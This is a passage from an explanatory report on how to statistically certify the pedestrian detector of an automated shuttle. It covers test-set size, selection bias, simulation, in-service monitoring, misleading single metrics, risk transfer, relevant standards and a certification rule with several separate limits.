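In a paper subtitled "Why You Will Never Have Enough Images", Goldman and Tsotsos argue that test sets cannot show that a vision model is safe enough in most domains. By a cautious estimate, a camera could take at least 10⁴⁰⁰ different photographs at 1,200 by 1,200 pixels, so any test covers a tiny fraction of them. They accept that a random sample would still give an accurate result, but object that image collections are not random samples. Dataset builders usually choose categories, such as red cars on sunny days, and then fill them with whatever search engines or photographers supply.

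They use a formula from survey statistics for the expected squared error of the measured accuracy.

mean squared error = E[ρ²] × ((N − 1) / n) × (1 − n/N) × σ²

N is the number of possible images and n the number in the test. σ² measures how much correctness varies between images and is at most 1/4. ρ is the correlation between whether an image is in the test set and whether the network classifies it correctly, and E[ρ²] is the average of its square. In a random sample, E[ρ²] is about 1/N, which cancels the N in the next factor. The error is then about σ²/n, so it shrinks as the test grows and barely depends on the number of possible images.

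For any other sample, the tester cannot work out ρ from the test data. If the tester substitutes the highest value E[ρ²] can have when n is less than half of N, which is n / (N − n), the formula reduces to about σ², so the upper limit on the error is the same for a thousand images as for a billion. Goldman and Tsotsos also give an example in which the correlation is about 0.1 and the test contains half of all possible images. The typical error is 5 percentage points, no better than with a random sample of 100 images. They cite a survey of 250,000 people that was only as accurate as a random sample of ten.

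The formula is correct, but it does not fully support the paper's conclusion. The error reaches its upper limit only if the network gets every test image right or every one wrong. The example with half of all images also can't be applied to smaller tests. If a test contains a billion images out of 10²⁰, the highest possible correlation is about 0.000003, so a correlation of 0.1 cannot occur. The example therefore doesn't show that a tester needs half of all possible images to get within 5 percentage points. The paper is right that more data cannot remove a selection bias of unknown size, as in the summer test.

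Weighting also doesn't remove all of the bias. Goldman and Tsotsos point out that weights correct the groups' shares but not biased selection within a group. Weather records may show how often fog occurs on the shuttle's route, but if the test drivers stay in the depot when fog is thick, the foggy encounters in the test will be too easy.

An exception in the paper applies well to the shuttle. A hospital that tests a network on every X-ray it took in a year can treat those images as a random sample if its X-rays change little from year to year. Similarly, an operator could record every encounter on its four streets for a year. The result would apply only to those streets, and only while traffic, buildings and the camera stay much the same. Selection bias would then be a minor problem, but the amount of data would still be a limitation, because one shuttle has about 60,000 encounters a year,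 which can support a miss rate of 1 in 20,000 at best.

Goldman and Tsotsos recommend that evaluators examine how a model reaches its decisions. For example, a ship detector that responds to the water around a ship would not be trustworthy. This examination can expose a bad shortcut, but it does not produce a failure rate to compare with a limit.

### Testing the channels of a redundant system

Redundancy can greatly reduce the test data needed. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) extends the safety assessment of the driverless freight train, whose detection channels together may miss no more than one obstacle in about 830,000. Showing this directly would take about 2.5 million obstacles without a miss, and one train that meets two obstacles a day would need more than 3,000 years to encounter that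 many. But if the six channels are independent, each may miss 4 per cent of obstacles, and 75 obstacles without a miss are enough to support that limit.

But a test on 75 obstacles cannot show that the channels are independent, and directly testing how often they miss the same obstacle would again require 2.5 million obstacles.

Peleska and colleagues analyse each network's layers and divide the possible images into classes according to how the network processes them. A statistical test based on these classes then estimates the network's remaining error probability and gives an upper confidence limit for it. They argue that the test must account for the network's internal structure to show that it has covered the network thoroughly. The method assumes that the tested images in a class represent the others, and the result applies to the railway only if the test reflects how often each class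 occurs there.

Goldman and Tsotsos are sceptical of structural tests in general. They cite experiments that found no significant correlation between how many of a network's neurons a test activates and how well the network performs. A test can activate every neuron and still have the same gaps as the training data. Those experiments used simpler coverage measures than the Bremen classes, so they do not refute the method. Still, a network not trained on tarpaulins may put a tarpaulin in the same class as an empty track.

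### Testing for known defects

Testers can also look for errors deliberately. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, propose a process with four steps:

1. Choose a measure of data quality and identify the kind of defect it can reveal.
2. Apply the measure to the test set, and add data if the result is below the target.
3. Run the model on the new data. If performance falls, for example because the miss rate rises, the new data have exposed a weakness.
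4. Repeat the process with another measure.

One such measure checks whether the test set contains every combination of a chosen number of conditions. The 972 scenarios in the first set of stop-sign experiments by Vassilev and colleagues contain only 150 different pairs of conditions. Each scenario covers 15 of them, so a few dozen scenarios can include every pair. The combinations may include absurd ones, such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow, which the tester has to filter out.

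Sahu and Carlan applied the process to a stop-sign recogniser and to a network that marks railway tracks in images. Both models performed worse on the enlarged test set, so the added data exposed weaknesses that the original set had missed.

The process assumes that engineers can list the dangerous kinds of defect and measure each one. Goldman and Tsotsos object to stress tests for a similar reason. A tester who uses only well-lit images will learn nothing about failures in the dark.

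These results, like those of the stop-sign experiments, cannot be used as a miss rate for the road. Dong and colleagues distinguish tests meant to find as many errors as possible from tests that estimate reliability. Still, if a shuttle misses three pedestrians in 100 foggy encounters, the certifier can refuse permission to operate in fog without waiting for 300,000 encounters.

### Simulation and monitoring in service

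A simulator can supply the missing test data. At ten seconds per encounter, 100 computers can run 300,000 encounters in a little over eight hours, in any mix of weather. The rule of 3/n then gives a bound on the miss rate for the simulated street. Applying that bound to the real street assumes that the detector misses simulated pedestrians as often as real ones.

Checking this assumption also takes data. Suppose a team reconstructs 1,000 recorded encounters in the simulator, and the detector gives the same result on each reconstruction as on the original recording. The upper bound on disagreement is still 3 in 1,000, which is 300 times the miss rate the simulation is supposed to support. Simulation is therefore more useful for comparing versions of a model and finding conditions where it performs poorly than for proving a very low miss rate.

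Monitoring the shuttles in service avoids the gap between simulated and real streets. Ten shuttles have about 600,000 encounters a year, enough to support a claim that the miss rate is at most 1 in 200,000 if no miss occurs. If the detector is much worse than expected and misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000, the fleet should record its first miss within about a week, and it should record ten misses on average for each failure.

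Monitoring a detector under a safety driver's supervision works only if someone notices the misses. If the detector overlooks a pedestrian who then steps back, the safety driver may have no reason to report anything, so the operator needs a separate sensor or reviewers who check the recordings. The model must also stay the same during monitoring, because a new version needs its own evidence. Monitoring exposes the public to the detector before the evidence is complete, which is acceptable only if the safety driver can reliably prevent a collision.

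Sahu and Carlan propose a runtime monitor that recognises unfamiliar inputs and blocks the network's output for them. Goldman and Tsotsos object that a car on a motorway cannot switch off its perception whenever an image looks unfamiliar, and that developers also have to test the monitor on images. The motorway objection carries less weight for a shuttle that can stop safely from 20 km/h, although each unnecessary stop has the same effect as a false alarm. The testing objection applies fully, because a monitor can add errors of its own. SMIRK's filter for unfamiliar objects added 2,762 misses within 80 m.

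### The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3

International standards do not yet settle how much data is enough. ISO (2025) circulated a draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, which covers statistical methods in its series on the robustness of neural networks. According to ISO's timetable, the vote on the draft closed on 28 April 2026. ISO still listed it as under development in June, so details may change.

Under the draft, developers must set and justify thresholds before the assessment and use test data that represent the intended domain. They must test disturbances separately where possible, and in meaningful combinations. If they divide the domain into parts, each part has its own threshold, so good results for the shuttle in clear weather could not make up for a failure in fog.

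After approval, the operator must regularly collect representative data and use them to check that the network still meets the original thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. If engineers adapt the network to different hardware, for example by storing its numbers less precisely, the draft recommends checking the thresholds again.

ISO's draft sets no universal pass mark and no minimum number of test cases, and it bases the decision on the measured value. In a direct test of how a network responds to a disturbance, for example, the network counts as robust if its measured failure rate is below the threshold. A pedestrian detector that detected the pedestrian in all 100 independent encounters would have a measured miss rate of zero and pass at any threshold, although the upper bound on its true miss rate is 3 per cent. A certifier who relies on the draft would have to add a confidence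 level and apply the threshold to the upper bound.

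## What one pass-or-fail figure hides, and what to require instead

Applying the threshold to an upper bound protects a certifier against a lucky test, but not against a figure that leaves out something important. A manufacturer can produce such a figure even with plenty of data and correct calculations.

### Accuracy on mostly empty images

Some detectors divide each image into regions and classify each region as containing a pedestrian or not, so the tester can count true negatives. Suppose a test has 1,000,000 regions, of which 100 contain a pedestrian. A detector that misses 50 of those 100 and raises no false alarms classifies 999,950 regions correctly, an accuracy of 99.995 per cent.

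| Detector | Pedestrians found | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds everyone | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Misses half | 50 | 0 | 99.995% |
| Finds everyone but raises false alarms | 100 | 60 | 99.994% |
| Never reports anything | 0 | 0 | 99.990% |

All four detectors would meet a pass mark of 99.99 per cent. The detector that misses half the pedestrians also ranks above the one that finds all of them but raises 60 false alarms. A larger test would not help, because the proportion of empty regions would stay the same.

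### Fewer false alarms in exchange for more misses

The F1 score leaves out true negatives, but it merges misses with false alarms.

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

In the shuttle's first test, the detector found 90 of 100 pedestrians and raised 18 false alarms, so its F1 score is 180 / 208 = 0.865. A detector that finds 82 of the 100 and raises 7 false alarms scores slightly higher, at 164 / 189 = 0.868, even though it misses 18 pedestrians instead of 10.

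Gharib and Bondavalli argue in *On the Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning Algorithms for Safety-critical Systems* that recall, precision and F1 come from information retrieval and mainly reflect correct predictions, although errors matter more for safety. This criticism is not quite right for recall, which is 1 minus the miss rate and so contains the same information, but it is fair for F1, which treats a missed pedestrian and a false alarm as equally bad. Adjusting the confidence threshold doesn't solve the problem, since reducing misses this way increases false alarms.

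They propose two thresholds instead. The system reports a pedestrian above the upper threshold, reports none below the lower one, and outputs "I do not know" in between. In an earlier example, a detector gave a child a confidence of 0.35 and a litter bin 0.40. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.6, both would fall in the middle band, and the shuttle could slow down for both. New measures then show how often the system outputs "I do not know", separately for real pedestrians and for everything else.

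This suits a vehicle that can safely slow down, but the measures omit how often the detector still misses a pedestrian, which is what a certifier most needs to know. Gharib and Bondavalli set the thresholds so strictly that they consider the remaining misses too few to count. If 1 pedestrian in 10,000 encounters still scores below the lower threshold, the miss rate is 40 times the pass mark of 1 in 400,000 from the town example. Their position paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how wide the middle band would have to be for a real detector.

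Unlike F1, the failure frequency weights errors by their chance of causing a failure, but it still lets a drop in one kind of error offset a rise in another. In town, Model A causes 2.0 failures per 100,000 hours through misses and 1.0 through false alarms. Suppose a new version raises 90 per cent fewer false alarms but misses 45 per cent more pedestrians. It causes 2.9 + 0.1 = 3.0 failures, so its score is the same. But false alarms mostly endanger passengers, while misses endanger people in the street, so the new version shifts risk from passengers to pedestrians.

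A safety gain from one part of a vehicle can also hide a loss from another. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, describe a hypothetical fleet that has 10 per cent fewer deaths than ordinary traffic, entirely because its cars have automatic emergency braking. The automated driver makes these cars more dangerous than they would be with a human at the wheel, but the lower total hides this. They cite an analysis of one driving automation feature in which early adopters had an estimated 11 per cent more crashes with the feature on than off.

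### Averages that include a dangerous street

Model A has 3 failures per 100,000 hours in town and 11 on the school street. If a shuttle spends 90 per cent of its hours in town and 10 per cent on the school street, the average is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 11 = 3.8, so the model passes if the limit is 5. But on the school street it fails at more than twice that limit, and 29 per cent of its failures happen there.

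The shuttle could spend up to a quarter of its time on the school street before the average reached 5. An operator whose average was above the limit could also pass by adding hours in town, although this would not make any child on the school street safer.

Certifiers should expect weak spots like this. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), statistical learning tends to keep overall error low by doing worse on rare cases in order to do better on common ones. Suppose a detector misses 1 per cent of ordinary pedestrians and 10 per cent of wheelchair users, who make up 1 in 1,000 training examples. If its miss rate for ordinary pedestrians falls from 1.00 to 0.99 per cent, its miss rate for wheelchair users can double to 20 per cent while the overall rate stays at about 1.01 per cent. The National Academies therefore recommend verifying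 performance in each scenario and choosing training data so that the model is most accurate where errors would do most harm.

The choice of test images can have a similar effect. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) runs one unchanged detector on three selections of images from the same driving dataset, ZOD. The detector performed much worse on the selection that favours images with a high estimated risk than on the other two. Miss rates were high for small and partly hidden pedestrians. That selection deliberately over-represents difficult images, so its results don't give a miss rate for the road. But a manufacturer would get a better figure for the same detector by reporting only the results from an ordinary selection.

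### Exposure that exists only on paper

The applicant often supplies the encounter rate. If the applicant declares 10 encounters an hour in town instead of 20, Model A's calculated failure frequency drops from 3 to 2 per 100,000 hours and the ratio of limit to failure frequency rises from 1.67 to 2.5, even though the model and the street are unchanged.

An applicant can report the lower number of encounters without lying, for example by counting only pedestrians who have already stepped off the kerb. If the excluded half of the encounters were harmless, the chance that a miss becomes a failure should double from 0.1 to 0.2, and the failure frequency would stay the same. An applicant who halves the number of encounters but leaves the chance at 0.1 gets a better score without improving the model.

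Differences in exposure also distort comparisons between companies. Developers of automated cars have often reported disengagements, in which a safety driver takes over from the system. Ben Simpson, a safety researcher at the British transport laboratory TRL, points out that the same system may disengage more often in a dense city than on a quiet motorway. People have still treated few disengagements per mile as a sign of safety.

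Human benchmarks have the same problem. According to Koopman and Widen, the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. An automated car that drives only on the safest roads could therefore beat the state average without being any better than the human drivers around it.

### Tuning the threshold to the test

A developer who has the test data can choose the confidence threshold that gives the best result on it. Suppose a test has 1,000 encounters, and the pedestrian who is hardest to detect gets a confidence of 0.31. A threshold just below 0.31 gives a measured miss rate of zero with as few false alarms as possible. But if encounters are independent, there is about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the next pedestrian will score lower than all the others. That chance is 400 times the pass mark in the town example.

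The upper bound of 3/n still holds in this simple case, so a certifier who uses it would not be misled about misses. It no longer holds if the developer also retrains the model on its test errors or sets a different threshold for each group of images. False alarms can increase on new data, as they did in SMIRK's later tests.

*Workshop Report* (Greer, Griffor and Wollman, 2019) records a disagreement among more than 110 people from industry, government and universities. Some worried that developers would design vehicles to pass the test, and suggested varying the test conditions. Others thought designing to the test was fine if it represents real traffic, and compared it to crash tests, which cover most but not all types of collision. Their view is reasonable for crash tests, because a stronger door also protects people in similar collisions. It is less convincing for a neural network, which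 can learn to recognise the pedestrians in a fixed set of images without getting better at finding others. Certifiers should therefore use images that the developer has never seen.

### Koopman's argument about concentrated risk

Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who originated the UL 4600 standard, has a more fundamental objection to relying on a total. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines that automated cars replace every human driver in the United States and annual road deaths fall from about 40,000 to 10,000. But all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, each killed by a car that was speeding and had just run a red light. Koopman expects that the public would reject this outcome despite the much lower total, and thinks they would have good reason to.

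He acknowledges that the example is extreme, but the school street shows a milder version of the problem. Suppose minibuses with human drivers have 6 failures per 100,000 hours everywhere on the shuttle's route. Model A would reduce the average to 3.8 but raise the rate on the school street to 11. Passengers and pedestrians in town would be safer, but schoolchildren would be at greater risk. Koopman and Widen call this risk transfer. They quote a researcher who doubts that people would accept a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, and cite a European Commission report that recommends that no category of road user should face a greater risk, even if the total falls.

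Koopman considers a single weighted metric "the wrong approach entirely", because any weighting, even a better one, allows the safety of one group to outweigh that of another. He prefers what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, which means setting a threshold for each concern and accepting only designs that meet all of them. A developer can then optimise whatever it likes, but a good result on one concern cannot make up for missing the threshold on another.

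The opposing view is that delaying automated cars also leads to deaths. Koopman and Widen cite a 2017 report that popularised the idea of putting automated cars into service once they are 10 per cent safer than human drivers. Anyone who refuses the 10,000 deaths and keeps human drivers accepts 40,000. Koopman replies that it would be better to start with a somewhat smaller reduction in deaths that avoids the concentration on children. His argument is persuasive when such an alternative exists, but it would be much weaker if the only choice were between 10,000 and 40,000 deaths. He supports it with a prediction of public reaction rather than a survey.

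His objection also applies to some weights more than others. The chance that a miss becomes a failure is a weight, but it describes what happens in the street, so an assessor can measure it. The objection applies when a formula weighs injuries to one group against benefits to another, because no measurement can determine the right exchange rate.

### The case for a single figure

Certification ends in a yes or no, so someone has to combine the evidence. If there is no published formula, the certifier combines it by judgement. Then an applicant cannot predict the result, and two certifiers may reach different decisions on the same evidence. People can inspect a published formula, even if it is flawed.

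A single figure also makes comparison easy. All four discussion groups at the workshop described by Greer and colleagues saw a strong need for widely adoptable ways to measure the safety of automated vehicles, partly to increase public trust. Some participants wanted minimum requirements so that they could compare manufacturers' test results, and the groups recommended making the results public. Many wanted measures of the whole vehicle's performance, which is a reason to prefer failure frequency to recall.

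A public limit also separates the value judgement from the measurement, as Levy and Perl argue. If the certifier instead decides case by case, it is hard to tell whether it refused a model because of bad results or because of a stricter attitude to risk.

These are good arguments for published limits, but they do not require that there be only one. A vehicle inspection also ends in a pass or fail, yet a car with good brakes still fails if its tyres are bald. An authority can publish five limits as easily as one. The workshop participants wanted a common method, but many also agreed that safety consists of many factors. Simpson and his colleagues at TRL reviewed possible measures by asking whether each had a recognised link to accidents, resisted manipulation, and gave reliable results. They concluded that the problem needs a set of measures.

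Ranking is the only task that needs a single figure. If ten models meet every limit, a buyer or an authority can rank them by total failure frequency.

### What standards and law ask for

Developers of a perception model for a road vehicle may encounter the following standards and laws.

| Document | Status | Does it cover road vehicles? |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard, third edition in 2023 | Yes, along with other autonomous products |
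| ISO 21448 | International standard, 2022 | Yes |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Publicly available specification, 2024 | Yes |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report for guidance, 2024 | It applies to all industries |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, adopted in 2024 | Not directly |
| prEN 18229-2 | European draft, still in development in December 2025 | Only where Article 15 applies |

None of them sets a pass mark for a perception model. UL 4600 requires a safety case and leaves manufacturers some freedom in how they support its claims. The version that Hoss and colleagues reviewed calls for false negative and false positive rates but does not prescribe how to measure them.

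According to Hoss and colleagues, the preliminary version of ISO 21448 required engineers to identify events that could trigger dangerous behaviour and assess their effects, but did not specify how to test perception. It was also written with driver assistance in mind, whereas the 2022 standard covers all levels of automation. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, note that ISO 21448 does not explicitly mention deep neural networks. They find that ISO/PAS 8800 gives the most comprehensive guidance on machine learning, recommending measures such as redundancy, robustness testing and more varied training data.

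*Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) warns that machine learning developers often use single metrics, and that these can hide safety problems because "metrics reduce information". It suggests using several metrics, such as one that counts only misclassifications relevant to safety. It says that trust in a metric depends on the number of test cases and a stated confidence level, such as 95 per cent. For software that detects people, the size of the test database should be based on the target failure rate. The operator should also collect data in service and intervene if the assumptions behind the safety assessment no longer hold. Because the document is a technical report, these are recommendations rather than requirements.

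Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and robust. Pavlitska and colleagues give automated driving as an example of a high-risk application, but Article 15 does not apply directly to road vehicles. The Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts products under certain existing EU laws, including those on the approval of motor vehicles and railways, from most of its requirements. The European Commission must instead take these requirements into account when it writes new rules under the existing laws. The EU's 2022 rules on fully automated vehicles therefore matter more for the shuttle at present.

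Where Article 15 does apply, the details are unfinished. In a non-binding guide revised on 10 December 2025, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), expects prEN 18229-2 to become the main standard for assessing accuracy and robustness once the EU adopts it. Until then, AESIA advises providers to document their metrics and thresholds and how to interpret them. One of its examples is a robustness test in which a classifier must still recognise a car after the tester rotates the image by 5 degrees. AESIA points out that passing this test does not guarantee the same result on other images. The National Law Review (July 2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

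### A rule with several limits

A certifier can still give a clear yes or no by setting several limits and requiring the applicant to meet all of them. The next table shows possible limits for the shuttle, in failures per 100,000 hours, and the estimates for Model A on a route with 90 per cent of hours in town and 10 per cent on the school street.

| Requirement | Limit | Model A |
|---|---|---|
| All failures, average over the route | 5 | 3.8 |
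| Failures from misses, average over the route | 4 | 2.8 |
| Failures from false alarms, average over the route | 3 | 1.0 |
| All failures on the worst street in the worst weather or light | 10 | 53 |

The separate limits for misses and false alarms deliberately add up to 7, more than the overall limit of 5, so that a manufacturer can trade one kind of error for the other within bounds. Strict half-and-half limits can reject a model only because its failures are split unevenly. The version of Model A that misses 45 per cent more pedestrians would have 4.06 failures from misses and 0.1 from false alarms, so it would meet the overall limit but fail the limit for misses.

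The applicant must show that the 95 per cent upper bound, not just the estimate, is within each limit. The certifier fixes the streets, conditions, threshold and counting rules before the test, so that the applicant cannot merge a bad condition with a good one afterwards.

The certificate also includes the declared encounter rates, here 20 an hour in town and 100 on the school street, and the operator checks them in service. This is much easier than checking the miss rate. The detector's log doesn't include the pedestrians it missed, but if it misses only one in 100,000, the log still gives an almost exact count of encounters, provided the operator removes false alarms and repeated detections of the same person. If an applicant declared 10 encounters an hour and the true rate were 20, the log would show about 240 in a 12-hour day instead of 120. When the count is clearly above the declared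 rate, the operator has to recalculate the failure frequency and stop the service on that street if the new figure exceeds a limit.

The last requirement is a safety case, because the numbers rest on claims they cannot support, such as that the test included people who had fallen in the road or that the safety driver would have noticed a miss. The applicant has to state each claim and give the evidence for it, including any weaknesses found by tests that deliberately looked for errors. Some workshop participants similarly wanted to tie every metric to a claim in the safety case, so that readers can see what each figure is meant to prove.

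### Model A under the rule

Model A's estimates meet the first three limits but fail the fourth by a wide margin. The next table applies its miss rates in clear weather, low sun and fog to both streets, giving failures per 100,000 hours. The calculation assumes that pedestrians are as common in fog and low sun as in clear weather, and that each condition occurs equally often on both streets.

| Street | Clear | Low sun | Fog | All conditions |
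|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 1.8 | 9.0 | 11.4 | 3.0 |
| School street | 5.0 | 41 | 53 | 11 |

Three of the six combinations exceed the limit of 10: fog in town, fog on the school street, and low sun on the school street. Model A's failure rate in fog on the school street is about 14 times its average of 3.8.

Model A's result for low sun in town is below the limit, but too close to it for a realistic test to confirm. If the other inputs match their estimates, the applicant would need about 67,000 encounters in low sun without a miss to pass. Model A would average 2.7 misses in that many encounters, and would have a 7 per cent chance of none. In clear weather in town, it would have a 77 per cent chance of passing with the same number of encounters.

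On the school street in clear weather, the applicant would need 333,000 encounters without a miss to pass, which would take one test shuttle 3,300 hours. Model A would have a 26 per cent chance of passing. Allowing three misses would raise that chance to 55 per cent, but the test would then need about 860,000 encounters.

More evidence is needed on how often false alarms cause failures, too. In the earlier example, with both inputs at their upper bounds, false alarms could cause up to 3.6 failures per 100,000 hours, above the limit of 3. Simulating ten times as many false alarms would lower that upper estimate to 1.7 if the same share ended in failure.

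If these tests succeed, the certifier can permit Model A on both streets in clear weather only. This excludes 15 per cent of the planned hours, which account for 53 per cent of the expected failures. The average over the remaining hours is 2.1 failures per 100,000. If the certifier had looked only at the estimated average of 3.8, it would have passed the model for every street in any weather.

The shuttle must then recognise when it has to stop running. The National Academies warn that a learned model for this purpose makes errors of its own that could threaten safety. Low sun is fairly predictable from the time of day and the direction of the street. For fog, the operator could use a roadside visibility sensor, so that the decision does not depend on the camera that has trouble seeing pedestrians.

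### What the rule costs

The main drawback of separate limits is the amount of test data they require. An applicant can pool all encounters to meet a single limit, but separate limits require a sample for each combination of street and condition, so four streets and three conditions require 12 samples. A certifier could divide these further, for example into children and adults, until no applicant could collect enough data for any group. It therefore makes sense to set separate limits only where there is reason to expect a higher rate or a vulnerable group, and to look for other weak spots with targeted tests.

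Adding limits also makes a good model more likely to fail by chance. If a model has a 95 per cent chance of meeting each of 12 limits, and the tests are independent, its chance of meeting all of them is 54 per cent. Longer tests can raise that chance, but they cost more.

The authority also has to make more value judgements. The limit of 10 for the worst condition is twice the overall limit, but no calculation justifies that ratio. If the authority set it at 5, Model A could not run on the school street, because its estimate in clear weather is exactly 5.0 and no test of realistic length could show that the true rate is no higher. Assessors also need time, expertise and judgement to evaluate safety cases, and a well-written one can be convincing even if a claim in it is wrong. The numerical limits provide some protection against that.

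Restricting the shuttle might also keep vehicles on the road that are more dangerous than it is. It does not in the example with human-driven minibuses, where minibuses with 6 failures per 100,000 hours cover the excluded 15 per cent of hours. The whole service then averages 2.7, compared with 3.8 if Model A drives all the time. Model A averages about 13 failures per 100,000 hours in fog and low sun, so the restriction reduces the total only if human drivers have fewer than that in the same conditions. If they have more, the limit for the worst condition makes the service less safe. The certifier should therefore compare Model A with human drivers on each street and in each condition before refusing permission.
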